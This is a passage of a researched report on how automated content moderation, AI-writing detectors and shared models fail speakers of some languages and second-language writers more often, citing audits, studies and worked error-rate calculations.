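The most detailed evidence comes from Twitter (now X) in September 2022, shortly before Elon Musk bought it. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) draws on all 375 million public tweets and retweets from a single day, collected about ten minutes after posting. The researchers sampled 45,000 original tweets in each of eight languages, and another 45,000 from each of four countries where people mostly tweet in English (the United States, India, Nigeria and Kenya). Three native speakers labelled each of the 540,000 tweets as hateful, offensive or neutral. They followed Twitter's policy, which defined hate as an attack on a protected group, such as a religion or nationality, and did not count ordinary insults.

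On average, 0.29% of tweets in the eight languages were hateful. About 80% of the hateful tweets were still online five months later. Twitter removed at most about 20%, because some users may have deleted their own tweets. It had suspended 8.4% of the accounts that posted hateful tweets and 8.2% of those that did not.

Twitter enforced its rules on scams and adult content more strictly than its rules on hate. In a statistical model that accounted for differences between tweets and their authors, scams were 29 percentage points more likely to disappear than neutral tweets, and adult content was 17 points more likely. The difference for hateful tweets was 0.2 points. Calls for violence were no more likely to disappear than other hateful tweets.

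The researchers also tested whether software could have found the hateful tweets. In each language they tried the most downloaded free classifiers and Jigsaw's Perspective, which did best in all eight. The last column of the table gives Perspective's average precision. The researchers ranked tweets by Perspective's score, calculated for each hateful tweet what share of the tweets ranked at or above it were hateful, and averaged those shares. A perfect ranking gives 1, and a random one gives roughly the share of all tweets that are hateful.

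| Language | Hateful tweets | Hateful tweets gone after five months | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.60% | 20% | 0.31 |
| Spanish | 0.32% | 18% | 0.28 |
| Portuguese | 0.11% | 9% | 0.21 |
| German | 0.25% | 16% | 0.12 |
| English | 0.19% | 26% | 0.11 |
| Arabic | 0.25% | 22% | 0.08 |
| Indonesian | 0.12% | 24% | 0.08 |
| Turkish | 0.50% | 23% | 0.02 |

The detector did worst in the three non-European languages. Part of the gap may arise because rarer targets are harder to rank well, and hate was rarer in Indonesian than in English. But rarity can't explain the Turkish score, which was only about a fifth of the English score even though hate was more than twice as common in Turkish.

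Removal rates did not follow the same pattern. English had the highest rate (15 of 58 hateful tweets) and Portuguese the lowest (3 of 32). With so few tweets, the researchers could reliably detect only gaps of about 18 to 26 percentage points from English. One version of their test suggested that removal rates differed between languages, but no single language stood out once they corrected for the number of comparisons. The audit therefore does not show that Twitter removed more hate in English, but it could have missed a considerable gap.

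Suspensions varied much more. Twitter suspended 27% of all accounts in the Arabic sample, compared with 11% in English and 2% in Spanish. It suspended only 12% of the Arabic accounts that had posted hate, so hate was not the main reason for the high Arabic rate. Spam is a plausible reason, because the Arabic sample had nearly twice as much adult content as the English one and its typical account had far fewer followers. The audit measured the disparity in suspensions but not how many of them were mistakes.

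No threshold gave a detector that was both precise and thorough in any language. GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from late 2025, caught most of the hateful tweets only by also flagging many that were not hateful. Many of the false alarms were crude insults that targeted no protected group, which made up 38% of the highest-scoring 0.5% of tweets. Others were tweets that quoted someone else's hate speech.

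### Why rarity ruins precision

Even if a hate speech detector wrongly flags only 1% of harmless posts, most of the posts it flags can be harmless. Suppose it catches 80% of hateful posts, and 0.29% of all posts are hateful. A million posts then include 2,900 hateful ones and 997,100 harmless ones. The detector flags 2,320 of the hateful posts and 9,971 of the harmless ones, so its precision, the share of its flags that are right, is about 19%.

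On a test set with equal numbers of hateful and harmless posts, almost 99% of the same detector's flags would be correct. Developers often use test sets with a far higher share of hateful posts than real platforms have, so their results can look much better than the performance users experience.

Precision also varies between languages even when the detector's error rates are the same. About 33% of this detector's flags would be correct at the French rate of 0.60%, but only about 8% at the Portuguese rate of 0.11%. If a platform deleted every flagged post, a much larger share of its removals would be mistakes in Portuguese than in French, even though a harmless post would have the same 1% chance of being flagged in both languages.

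To reach 90% precision at the average rate of hate, the detector would have to flag no more than about one harmless post in 3,900. That is difficult because so many harmless posts contain the same insults as hateful ones. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it would wrongly flag nearly a million of the roughly 98 million original tweets posted that day in the eight languages.

According to an internal Facebook document cited in Lien and Vishwanath's *Linguistic Inequity in Facebook Content Moderation*, algorithms for detecting terrorist content in Arabic were wrong 77% of the time in the Middle East and North Africa. If this means that 77% of flagged posts were harmless, it is close to the 81% in the example above, and the algorithms might still have left more than 99% of harmless Arabic posts alone.

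### Too much and too little moderation at once

Speakers of a language may complain that a platform deletes their harmless posts and that it leaves abuse online. Both complaints can be true, because a detector that is less accurate in that language can make more errors of both kinds.

For example, a detector for another language might catch only 50% of hate and wrongly flag 3% of everything else. In a million posts with the average rate of hate, it would miss 1,450 hateful posts and wrongly flag about 29,900 harmless ones. The better detector in the earlier example would miss 580 and wrongly flag about 10,000. A stricter threshold would wrongly flag fewer harmless posts in the second language, but more hate would stay up.

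Changes in vocabulary can cause a filter to flag harmless posts and miss hateful ones. *Think Outside the Data* (Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha, 2025) draws on interviews with 22 people who build moderation tools or language technology for Tamil, Swahili, Maghrebi Arabic (the Arabic of Morocco, Algeria and Tunisia) and Quechua, a group of indigenous languages in the Andes. One Swahili researcher said that people spread hatred around Kenya's 2007 election with the word "madoadoa", meaning spots, but had switched to phrases from a popular song by the 2022 election. A filter trained on the older posts could flag a description of a spotted dress and miss the newer attacks.

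### Arabic and Hebrew on Meta's platforms

In May 2021, fighting between Israel and Hamas led to a surge of posts on Facebook and Instagram. Palestinians complained that the platforms were removing their posts, while others complained that incitement and antisemitism stayed up. Meta, which owns both platforms, commissioned a review from the consultancy BSR, published in September 2022.

BSR found mistaken removals and missed violations in both Arabic and Hebrew. Meta wrongly removed more posts per user in Arabic, and its systems flagged possible violations in Arabic at a much higher rate before anyone reported them. Meta missed more violations in Hebrew. It had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew, and it had lost Hebrew-speaking staff and contractors in the weeks before the fighting. Its rules on terrorist organisations, which partly reflect legal obligations, also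 led it to scrutinise Arabic posts more.

Some mistaken removals had lasting effects because Meta could give the user a strike when it removed a post. Accumulated strikes made an account's posts less visible or restricted what its owner could do. Meta cancelled a strike if the user appealed successfully, but mistaken strikes remained on the accounts of people who didn't appeal. A journalist who posted often during the fighting could lose much of their audience through errors that each affected one post.

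BSR suggested that Meta investigate whether its Arabic classifiers made more errors on the Palestinian dialect and whether it was sending posts to reviewers who did not understand the dialect. Neither possible cause explains the best-known mistake. A worker at one of Meta's outsourced services was copying terms from a US government list that included the Al Aqsa Brigade, an armed group, and added #AlAqsa to a list of blocked hashtags. This hid the hashtag from search results, although people were using it for posts about the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of Islam's holiest sites.

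The review does not establish how much less accurate moderation was in Arabic. BSR adjusted for the number of Arabic and Hebrew speakers, but not for how much each group posted. If Arabic speakers had posted twice as much per person about the fighting as Hebrew speakers, they would have had about twice as many mistaken removals per person at the same false-positive rate. BSR saw internal data that could have helped answer this question, but judged it unfit to publish in detail. Nobody had reliable figures for how much content in Israel and Palestine broke the rules.

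Meta later introduced one classifier for Hebrew and another for Arabic dialects. 7amleh, a Palestinian digital rights organisation, welcomed both in 2023 and asked for data on how accurately the Hebrew classifier detected hate speech. In November 2024 Meta began identifying the dialect of Arabic posts and sending them to the moderators most likely to understand it. Meta (2025) said it expected this to reduce errors, but gave no error rates from before or after the change.

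By June 2025, Meta counted 16 of BSR's 21 recommendations as fully implemented, including four that it had completed before the review came out. It decided not to track how common hate against particular groups, such as Jews or Muslims, is, citing limited resources. It also shelved work on giving users more specific reasons for strikes, though it said it already did so in the vast majority of cases. Two years after the review, the free-expression organisation ARTICLE 19 argued in its statement *Israel and Palestine* that Meta was still removing too much Palestinian content and too little incitement in Hebrew. Without error rates for each language, outsiders cannot tell how much the changes helped.

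### What Meta has said about mistaken removals

In the January 2025 statement *More speech and fewer mistakes*, Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, wrote that Meta had been removing millions of items a day in December 2024, and that one or two in every ten of those removals may have been mistakes. This overall estimate corresponds to a precision of 80% to 90%. That is much higher than the 19% in the earlier example, but removals for spam and nudity may be easier to get right than removals for hate.

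Kaplan gave no breakdown by language. If the true average error rate was 15%, half of the removals in one language could still have been mistakes. This would be the case if, for example, that language accounted for 5% of removals and the error rate across all the others was about 13%.

*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (2026) found that, of the platforms it analyzed, only Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn and X reported measures of their automated moderation by language, as European law requires. This requirement covers the official languages of the European Union, so it does not apply to Arabic, Hebrew or Tamil.

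### Users of four low-resource languages

For languages that no company reports on, researchers have had to ask users. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American non-profit, surveyed 562 frequent social media users in ten countries for *Content Moderation in the Global South* (Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur, 2025). Overall, 41% said a platform had removed or restricted their content. The rate was 58% in the survey for Tamil, 42% for Quechua, 41% for Maghrebi Arabic and 22% for Swahili.

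These are reported removals, and some of the posts may have broken the rules. The survey had no comparison group of English speakers in a country such as the United States, so it does not show that users of these languages lose more posts than others. Even the gap between Tamil and Kiswahili could reflect different topics, platforms or government pressure. Many Tamil respondents suspected political censorship, and local laws let governments in the region demand removals.

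The interviews that accompanied the survey show more about how errors happen. Some Quechua speakers deliberately posted in Quechua instead of Spanish because platforms often did not moderate it. Former Quechua moderators said they had to leave harmful posts up when a term had no Spanish equivalent and so fell outside the written policy. Tamil users complained that platforms ignored caste-based harassment because policies written in the United States did not list caste as a protected characteristic. In these cases, a more accurate classifier would not help unless the company also changed its rules.

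### Data and text processing

People who build moderation tools need examples of real abuse, and platforms control most of those examples. Researchers told Shahid and colleagues that Twitter's free access in 2018 and 2019 covered only the previous two weeks of tweets. Meta, X and Reddit later restricted access further, and TikTok offered its data service only to researchers in the United States and Europe. Some researchers gave up studying abuse in their own regions.

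Companies have the posts but may lack good labels for them, and some fill the gaps with poor substitutes. Quechua researchers described systems that relied on Bible translations and the diaries of colonial-era priests. Swahili researchers said that Google Translate used outdated forms of Sheng, a mixture of Swahili and English, and missed newer ones. These sources provide few examples of how people insult each other online today.

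More data would not solve everything. In the Twitter audit, English, the best-resourced language, had lower average precision than French, Spanish or Portuguese. Software can also lose information before it reaches a classifier.

Language models break text into short pieces called tokens, usually ones that occur often in their training data. This works well for English, which has plenty of data and relatively simple word forms. In Quechua, a single word can express what takes a phrase in English. "Rimanqakuma" means "they will definitely speak" and combines "rima-" (speak), "-nqa" (the future) and "-kuma" (emphasis). A system trained on little Quechua may split the word in the wrong places, making it harder for the model to connect the word with others about speaking. One Quechua researcher reported much better results with a tokenizer that followed the language's grammar.

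Other steps can reverse a word's meaning or hide an insult. Many older systems reduce words to a root, so "beautiful" and "beautify" both become "beauty". A Tamil researcher found that this turned a word for nipples, common in sexual harassment, into the root for "sprout", so the classifier ignored it. Large language models usually skip this step, but they still depend on tokens.

People also mix languages in one sentence and write them in Latin letters. Software that identifies languages often mislabels posts that mix Tamil and English as English, and may then pass them to the wrong filter.

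A common answer is to train one model on many languages, so that it can apply what it learned from English to the others. *Toward Better Automated Content Moderation in Low-Resource Languages* describes how Meta, Google and others began deploying such models for dozens of languages. But adding languages to a model of limited size can make it worse at each of them. The tool builders interviewed for the paper were mostly describing models such as mBERT and XLM-RoBERTa, which were already several years old, so the newest models may have fewer of these problems. The interviews identify ways errors can arise but do not measure how often they do.

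### Dialects and human reviewers

Human review does not help much if the reviewer cannot understand the post. Elswah and colleagues found that companies gave Tunisian moderators posts from the Gulf, whose dialect they knew less well, and that Kenyans moderated most Swahili posts, including those from Tanzania. Quechua varieties differ greatly and have few fixed spelling rules, but some companies expected a handful of moderators to cover them all.

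Moderators had to review 700 to 1,000 items a day, which leaves 29 to 41 seconds for each in an eight-hour shift without breaks. A moderator who meets an unfamiliar phrase has little time to look it up.

The right decision can also depend on the country. TikTok allowed Kenyans to post videos about khat, a plant chewed as a stimulant, but removed such videos from Tanzania. Moderators said they often forgot which rule applied where. JamiiForums, a Tanzanian platform, avoids some of this confusion by assigning moderators to content from their own country. It has about three million users, so its method may be hard to copy on a platform with billions.

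Translation lets a company use reviewers who do not know the language, but it can remove the evidence they need. Lien and Vishwanath took four Mandarin phrases from a leaked Facebook document, along with the machine translations that Facebook had given its reviewers. One phrase that meant "You go die" had become "Monkey", which nobody could recognise as a threat. When the researchers showed the translations to Americans and the originals to Mandarin speakers in Taiwan, the two groups differed significantly over what broke the rules. Because the survey used only four phrases and its respondents came from different cultures, it cannot show how often translation leads to a wrong decision.

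### Moderators per language

European transparency reports allow comparisons of moderator staffing across languages. *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* divided the number of moderators for each language by the amount of content in it. For Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic, this ratio averaged 55% of the English level on YouTube and 7.5% on X. YouTube gave most other European languages it covered more moderators relative to content than English.

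About 16 million people in the European Union, or 14% of X's users there, used the platform without any moderators for their national language, according to The Media Leader's *Social platforms’ ‘language blind spots’ in content moderation bring brand safety concerns*. X had about as many moderators for Italian as for Bulgarian, although there were 78 times as many Italian posts. The figures cover mid-2023 to autumn 2024, and staffing has probably changed since.

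X had 27 moderators per million daily posts in English and about 7% of that, or roughly two, in Arabic. If each reviews 100 posts an hour for eight hours, two moderators can review about 1,600 posts a day. If 0.25% of Arabic posts are hateful, as in the 2022 sample, a million posts contain 2,500 hateful ones. Even if software put every hateful post at the top of the queue, the two moderators could not review them all, and they also have other kinds of violations to review. The 27 English moderators could review 21,600 posts, more than ten times the expected number of hateful ones.

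Commercial priorities probably explain part of the difference. One of the tool builders had worked on a trust and safety team that put the United States first because most of the company's revenue came from outside the Global South. *Inequalities and Content Moderation* makes a similar argument about African markets that companies regard as unprofitable. Shahid and colleagues cite a report that Meta spent 87% of its misinformation budget on the United States, where about 10% of its users live.

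Besides profit, differences between countries in regulation and in the amount of harmful content could affect how many moderators companies assign to each language. Some companies also seem to aim for at least one moderator per language regardless of volume, which would explain why Bulgarian and Italian had similar numbers of moderators on X.

### Spending or technical limits

Tonneau and colleagues conclude that persistent hate "reflects resource allocation, not technical limits". Their detectors were poor at making final decisions but useful for deciding what people should review first. About half of all hateful tweets were in the highest-scoring 3.2%. The researchers simulated a system in which software ranked tweets by likely hatefulness and early engagement (likes, replies and shares), and three moderators reviewed each top-ranked tweet.

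With the staff that X reported in 2023, this system would have prevented about a quarter of engagement with hateful tweets, averaged over the six languages with staffing figures. Engagement would have fallen meaningfully in English, French and German, but hardly at all in Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese. Preventing 80% of the engagement would have cost about 1.3% of Twitter's annual revenue for English and about $21 million for German. Both amounts are well below the maximum fines under British and German law.

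The case for technical limits is stronger when all eight languages are included. The cost then rises to 7.9% of revenue, or about $400 million a year, and finding 80% of hateful tweets, including the many that hardly anyone sees, would cost 16.6% of revenue. Weak detectors account for part of the cost, because moderators must read more harmless tweets for each hateful one they find. Arabic would need at least ten times as many moderators as German for a similar result, but most of that difference could come from volume, since there were more than nine times as many Arabic tweets as German ones.

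The simulation also provides little evidence about mistaken removals. It assumes that moderators recognise hate, which is doubtful when the dialect is unfamiliar. Adding reviewers would protect harmless posts only if the company also stopped letting the software delete posts without human review.

People disagree about what counts as hate, so no amount of money would produce a perfect detector, but that disagreement does not explain the gap between languages. Annotators labelled tweets as hateful, offensive or neutral, and their agreement was highest in Turkish, at 0.65, and lowest in Spanish, at 0.36, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Yet the detector's average precision was 0.02 in Turkish and 0.28 in Spanish. The researchers found only one widely used free classifier for Turkish, compared with five for English. If Turkish speakers can agree on the labels, a company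 could pay them to label more tweets, train a detector on the results and measure how much of the gap remains.

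## AI-writing detectors and second-language writers

Since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, many universities have used software that estimates whether a person or an AI model wrote a text. A false positive is a human-written text that the software labels as AI-written. It does little harm if a teacher rereads the essay, talks to the student and drops the matter, but it can also start a misconduct case. In 2023 researchers found that popular detectors wrongly flagged most of a set of essays by people writing in English as a second language. The best current detectors make far fewer mistakes, but weaker ones are still in use.

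### How detectors score a text

Some detectors measure how predictable a text is. A language model goes through the text one token at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. The detector takes the logarithm of the probability of each token that the writer actually chose, averages these logarithms and reverses the sign:

entropy = −(1/N) × Σ log P(token | all earlier tokens)

Raising e to this power gives the text's perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model was choosing between at each step. AI-generated text usually has low perplexity because language models mostly pick likely tokens. According to the research group Epoch AI, the commercial detector GPTZero also uses "burstiness", which is how much predictability varies across the text.

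People with a small vocabulary write predictable text too. A learner of English may write "very important" where a native speaker writes "pivotal", and a language model gives the common phrase a higher probability. In *Different Time, Different Language*, Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026) used a small Llama model to measure the entropy of the essays from the 2023 study. Chinese students' English exam essays were more predictable, with an average entropy of 2.5 (a perplexity of about 12), compared with 2.99 (about 20) for American schoolchildren's essays.

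Grammar mistakes, by contrast, make text less predictable, because a misspelt word or a wrong ending is improbable. In Czech, where words have many endings to get wrong, Al Ali and colleagues found that non-native speakers' essays were less predictable than those of native schoolchildren. If a detector flags predictable text, the learners most at risk may be those who write simple, correct English.

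Other detectors are trained classifiers. In *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*, Emi and Spero (2024) describe how their company, Pangram, builds one. They start with about 28 million human documents from 2021 or earlier, have language models write counterparts to some of them, and train a neural network to tell the two apart. Then they run the network on the rest of the human documents, collect the ones it wrongly flags as AI, and train it again on those and new AI counterparts. This should reduce errors on learners' essays if the human documents include enough such essays.

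Researchers disagree about how different the two kinds of detector are. *Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026) argues that trained detectors mostly pick up the same signal as predictability scores, which is how typical a text is. If so, developers could not remove the bias without removing the signal the detectors rely on. But Al Ali and colleagues tested three detectors in Czech and found only weak correlations between their scores and entropy, averaging 0.2 at most. The two results may be compatible, because a classifier could respond to a kind of typicality that one small model's entropy does not capture.

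Both kinds of detector need a threshold. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) propose starting from a "policy cap", the highest false-positive rate the user will accept, and adjusting the threshold until the detector meets that cap on a relevant sample of human writing. With a cap of 0.5% and 10,000 human texts, the detector may flag at most 50, but the cap does not control whose texts those are.

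### The 2023 study by Liang and colleagues

*GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul et al., March 2023) tested seven detectors: Originality.AI, GPTZero, ZeroGPT, Sapling, Crossplag, one from Quill.org and one from OpenAI. The test used 91 essays for the TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers, from a Chinese educational forum, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. All the essays predate ChatGPT, so every flag as AI-written was an error.

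On average, the detectors flagged 61.2% of the TOEFL essays and 5.2% of the American ones. Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 89 were flagged by at least one detector and 18 by all seven. If the detectors' errors had been independent, all seven would have flagged the same essay in about three cases at most. The text of those 18 essays was significantly more predictable than that of the rest.

The researchers then asked ChatGPT to make the word choices in the TOEFL essays sound more like a native speaker's. The average false-positive rate fell from 61.2% to 11.8%, and only one essay was flagged as AI-written by all seven detectors. When they asked ChatGPT to simplify the American essays as if a non-native speaker had written them, the rate rose from 5.2% to 56.7%.

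Pangram, whose detector was not in the study, objects that Liang and colleagues still counted essays as human-written after ChatGPT had modified them. This is a serious problem for the result on American essays, because the detectors may have been responding to ChatGPT's changes. The objection cannot explain the TOEFL result, where using ChatGPT made the detectors *less* likely to flag an essay, and it does not affect the 61.2% figure, which comes from the original essays.

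A better objection is that one group of writers was sitting an exam for university-level English and the other was about 13 years old, so the gap may partly reflect the task or the writers' age. Liang and colleagues acknowledged that their samples were small and that most of the detectors relied on GPT-2, a model from 2019. But they found the same tendency in 1,574 papers accepted by a machine-learning conference and submitted before ChatGPT's release. Abstracts from countries where English is not the native language were slightly more predictable, even among papers with similar review scores.

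### Replies and later tests

Turnitin, whose detector many universities have used, was not in the study either, as *Contra generative AI detection in higher education assessments* (2023) points out. The company replied that its own tests showed a significant difference between native and non-native writers only for texts shorter than its 300-word minimum, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026). Other detectors have since faced the same 91 TOEFL essays:

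| Detector | TOEFL essays wrongly flagged |
|---|---|
| Average of seven, March 2023 | 61.2% |
| GPTZero, October 2023 | 7.7% |
| Pangram, 2024 | 0% |
| Plagramme, 2025 | 23.1% |

The GPTZero and Pangram figures come from Emi and Spero, who are researchers at Pangram. They kept the 91 essays out of their training data, but other developers may have trained on them, since Liang and colleagues published them. Emi and Spero also reported no errors on 3,907 essays by English learners in American schools, and an error rate of 0.09%, or about five essays, on 5,600 essays by students at Asian universities.

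Al Ali and colleagues found that Plagramme, a commercial detector, flagged none of the American essays. Its scores barely correlated with entropy, so something other than predictability must have caused the gap. In Czech, Plagramme was about equally accurate for native and non-native writers.

*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) provides the best independent evidence on student-like writing. The researchers studied nearly 7,500 applications to an American master's programme, each with five essays of 250 to 500 words, and treated any flag on an essay from before ChatGPT as an error. At its strictest setting, GPTZero flagged 0.1% to 0.3% of those essays, depending on the year, and Pangram flagged at most 0.1%. The researchers found no evidence of a higher error rate among international applicants or people who had taken an English test.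 However, at these rates GPTZero can have wrongly flagged only a few dozen applicants, so the study could have missed a moderate difference. Applicants to a competitive programme also probably write better English than many students.

Tests of newer versions have found few errors on general writing. Epoch AI gave the versions available in June 2026 about 495 passages, each about 500 words long, by established bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none, and Originality.ai flagged 19, mostly fiction. Finding none in a sample this size is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.6%. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), Pangram 4 flagged two of 20,100 older web pages. Neither test compared native with non-native writers.

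Short texts are still harder for detectors. Jabarian and Imas tested four detectors on 1,992 human-written passages, which ranged from novels to restaurant reviews but included no student essays. At a threshold of 0.5, Pangram flagged none of the passages as AI-written, Originality.ai flagged 0.1% and GPTZero flagged 0.7%. On passages under 50 words, the rates reached 2.5% for Pangram and 3.3% for GPTZero in the worst genre.

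Many free detectors are much worse. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 public detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native speakers had sent to an editing service before ChatGPT existed. False-positive rates ranged from 0% to 100%, and six detectors flagged more than 85% of the manuscripts. Rates that high make a detector useless for this kind of text, but they don't show that it is biased against non-native speakers, because the study had no manuscripts by native speakers for comparison.

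Each manuscript also had a second version, which a native-speaking editor had corrected. With the author and content unchanged, editing cut the false-positive rate of one detector, MAGE, from 16.7% to 7.6%, but raised that of another, Fast-DetectGPT, from 25.2% to 31.6%. More polished English therefore does not reliably protect a writer from being falsely flagged.

Some recent work still finds a gap. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) cites a comparison by Stowe and colleagues from the same year, in which sixteen systems labelled English learners' essays as AI-written more often. It also criticises such comparisons for considering only who the writer is as a cause, when the conditions of writing may also matter. By contrast, *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) argues that carefully developed detectors need not be biased against non-native writers.

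The gap therefore seems to have almost closed for recent versions of Pangram and GPTZero on English texts of at least 250 words. It was still wide for Plagramme in 2025. The evidence on Turnitin comes from the company itself, and there is little evidence on how any current tool handles short texts by second-language writers. Pangram's model card for version 3.3, from May 2026, lists fewer false positives on non-native English among its improvements, which suggests that the previous version still made some.

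The 61% figure is thus a poor guide to current detectors, though critics still use it. Goldbach (2026), in *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper*, cites it as evidence that detectors are failing, without saying that the tests date from 2023.

### When a student uses AI to correct the English

Even an accurate detector can flag second-language writers more often, because they have more reason to use AI for help with their English. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested detectors on abstracts from 2013 to 2015. The detectors flagged none of the originals, but after an AI model lightly refined the text, Pangram flagged 64% and GPTZero 38%.

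When a detector flags a student who used AI only to correct their language, the flag is a false accusation if the university allows that use and correct if it forbids it. In the most recent admissions cycle that Isley and colleagues studied, GPTZero classed at least one essay as AI-written for 69% of international applicants and 39% of domestic ones. The programme had banned AI language correction, so the gap mostly reflects a difference in conduct, not in error rates. A strict rule would still fall more heavily on international students.

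### One university's year

Pangram's *All About False Positives in AI Detectors* cites Turnitin's stated false-positive rate of 0.51% of documents for academic writing and contrasts it with Pangram's own stated rate of 0.004%. Suppose students at a large university submit 100,000 papers a year and write 80,000 of them honestly. The expected number of false flags would be 408 at Turnitin's rate (80,000 × 0.0051) and about three at Pangram's.

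A student who submits 30 honest essays over a degree has a 14% chance (1 − 0.9949^30) of being falsely flagged at least once at Turnitin's rate, and a 0.1% chance at Pangram's.

Some groups may also have a higher false-flag rate than the average. If second-language writers wrote 8,000 of the honest papers and the detector flagged 3% of them, they would receive 240 of the 408 false flags, although the overall rate would still be 0.51%. Each of these students would have a 60% chance of at least one false flag in 30 essays.

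These calculations assume that the errors are independent, which is doubtful for a writer whose style stays the same. Someone who uses the same few hundred common words and sentence patterns in every essay can be wrongly flagged for the same reason each time.

The admissions essays allow a rough check of whether false flags keep hitting the same people. At GPTZero's loosest setting, which also counts "mixed" verdicts, Isley and colleagues found false flags on 1.4% of essays and for 6.4% of applicants in 2020. With five essays each, 6.8% of applicants would have been flagged if errors were independent, and 1.4% if they always hit the same people. The errors in that group were therefore close to independent. However, the applicants wrote about a different subject in each essay, and few of them probably had the very limited vocabulary that caused false flags in 2023.

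The assumption that errors are independent matters most when a student has two flags. If it were true, a detector would flag both of an honest student's next two essays about once in 38,000 times, and a disciplinary panel could reasonably treat the second flag as strong confirmation. But if the student's style caused both flags, the second adds almost no evidence that the student used AI.

### From a flag to an accusation

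A plagiarism checker finds the source of a copied paragraph, so a panel can compare the two texts. Goldbach, who spent a decade building plagiarism-detection tools, points out that an AI detector produces a number without explaining what it found. With neither a source nor an explanation to examine, a teacher has little to check, and an honest student cannot refute the number by pointing to an error in it.

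A detector's good record can make this worse. Suppose that, in the example, the other 20,000 papers are AI-written and the detector catches 85% of them. It then flags 17,000 AI-written papers and 408 honest ones, so almost 98% of its flags are right, and teachers will learn to trust it. But many guilty students will admit what they did. If nine in ten do, the disputed cases are 1,700 AI-written papers and 408 honest ones, so 19% of the students who deny using AI are telling the truth. A panel that assumes the detector is right in 98% of disputed cases will convict too many students.

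Washington State University cancelled its detection contract in February 2026, according to Token Runner's *Detectors Out* (2026). Between 2023 and 2025, a third of the AI cases that reached the university's hearing boards ended in a finding of "not responsible" because the detector was the only evidence. Some of those students may have used AI, but all of them went through a hearing that the evidence could not support. In one term the detector checked nearly 150,000 assignments, and the university estimated that, at a 1% error rate, it had wrongly flagged almost 1,500 of them. That estimate is somewhat too high for that rate because it assumes that every assignment was honest.

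Some Chinese universities instead require a low detector score. People's Daily Online's *As Chinese universities use AI detectors to screen theses* (2026) reports that a thesis whose "AI rate" is over the limit can be barred from its defence even if it passes the plagiarism check. After five rounds of revisions, a detector still classed one student's thesis as 30% AI-generated, though the report does not establish whether the student had used AI. An honest student in that position has to rewrite sentences until the score falls, and Liang and colleagues warned in 2023 that second-language writers might end up using AI to do so.

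Several American universities have decided against detectors. Vanderbilt turned off Turnitin's detector in August 2023, after estimating that it could have wrongly flagged about 750 of the 75,000 papers submitted in 2022. According to Token Runner, Yale has also disabled Turnitin's detector, the University of Wisconsin–Madison chose not to offer one, and Cornell considers detection unlikely to be a workable solution.

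Turning the software off does not end the suspicion. *Grappling with 'homework scams,' US universities shun AI detectors* (Chopra, 2026) reports that chatbots have made cheating on written work very easy. Teachers who can no longer consult a detector may rely on their own impressions, which can be much less accurate. Isley and colleagues had five admissions officers judge up to 100 essays each, half of them AI-written according to GPTZero. When the officers leaned towards calling an essay AI-written, GPTZero had classed it as human about a third of the time. The officers also gave lower marks to essays they suspected, even after the researchers accounted for quality. Students who lose marks this way are not accused of anything, so they have nothing to appeal against.

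Experienced readers can do far better. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* cites a study in which five people who used language models daily made one error on 300 articles. Most universities could not have such a panel read every essay, but they could have one review flagged essays before anyone contacts the student. Goldbach wants universities to assess how students develop and defend their work as well as the finished paper. An honest second-language writer could then use drafts and a conversation about the argument as evidence against a detector's score, provided the examiner does not mistake hesitant spoken English for ignorance of the essay.

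## When many systems fail the same person

A single error does little harm partly because another system may judge the same person correctly. In a systemic failure, every system gets that person wrong. Studies since 2022 have found such failures far more often than simple calculations of chance predict, though researchers disagree about whether those calculations are the right ones. Philosophers also disagree about whether shutting a few people out everywhere is worse than refusing many people once.

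### The homogenization ratio

Any set of imperfect systems will sometimes fail the same person by coincidence. To correct for this, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, compare the share of people whom every system fails with the share to expect if the systems' errors were unrelated:

homogenization ratio = share of people whom every system fails ÷ (failure rate of system 1 × failure rate of system 2 × ...)

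If three spam filters each fail 5% of honest senders, all three would fail 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.0125%, of them by chance. If all three actually fail 1%, the ratio of the actual rate to the chance rate is 80. A ratio of 1 means that the failures overlap no more than expected by chance. In 2023, seven AI detectors all flagged the same 18 essays, when at most three would be expected by chance, so the ratio was about six or more.

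The highest possible ratio depends on how accurate the systems are. Three copies of a filter that fails 5% of senders would all fail the same 5%, for a ratio of 400. Three copies of a filter that fails 30% would have a ratio of only 11, although they would shut out six times as many people. A ratio is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many people the systems shut out.

Unequal error rates between groups also raise the ratio, even if the filters have nothing in common. If 5% of a population faces a false-positive rate of 8.6% and everyone else faces 0.6%, the average rate is 1%. Three filters with these rates, whose errors are unrelated within each group, would all wrongly flag the same 32 or so people in a million. If everyone faced the average rate, that number would be one in a million, so the ratio is about 32. Nearly all of the 32 people belong to the smaller group.

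### Shared data and shared models

Bommasani and colleagues wanted to know whether systems built from the same parts fail the same people. They first tested shared training data. In one experiment, they used American census records to train three models to predict whether a person had a job, whether they had health insurance, and how their income compared with the poverty line. In one version, they trained all three models on the same people's records, and in the other, they trained each model on a different random sample of the same size.

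Across three datasets and four kinds of model, models trained on the same records failed the same people more often than models trained on different records, with some exceptions. Average error rates were almost identical in both cases, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have seen little difference. In the census data, the overlap was much clearer for individuals than for racial groups, where the ratio stayed close to 1. An audit that compared only racial groups would have missed most of the overlap.

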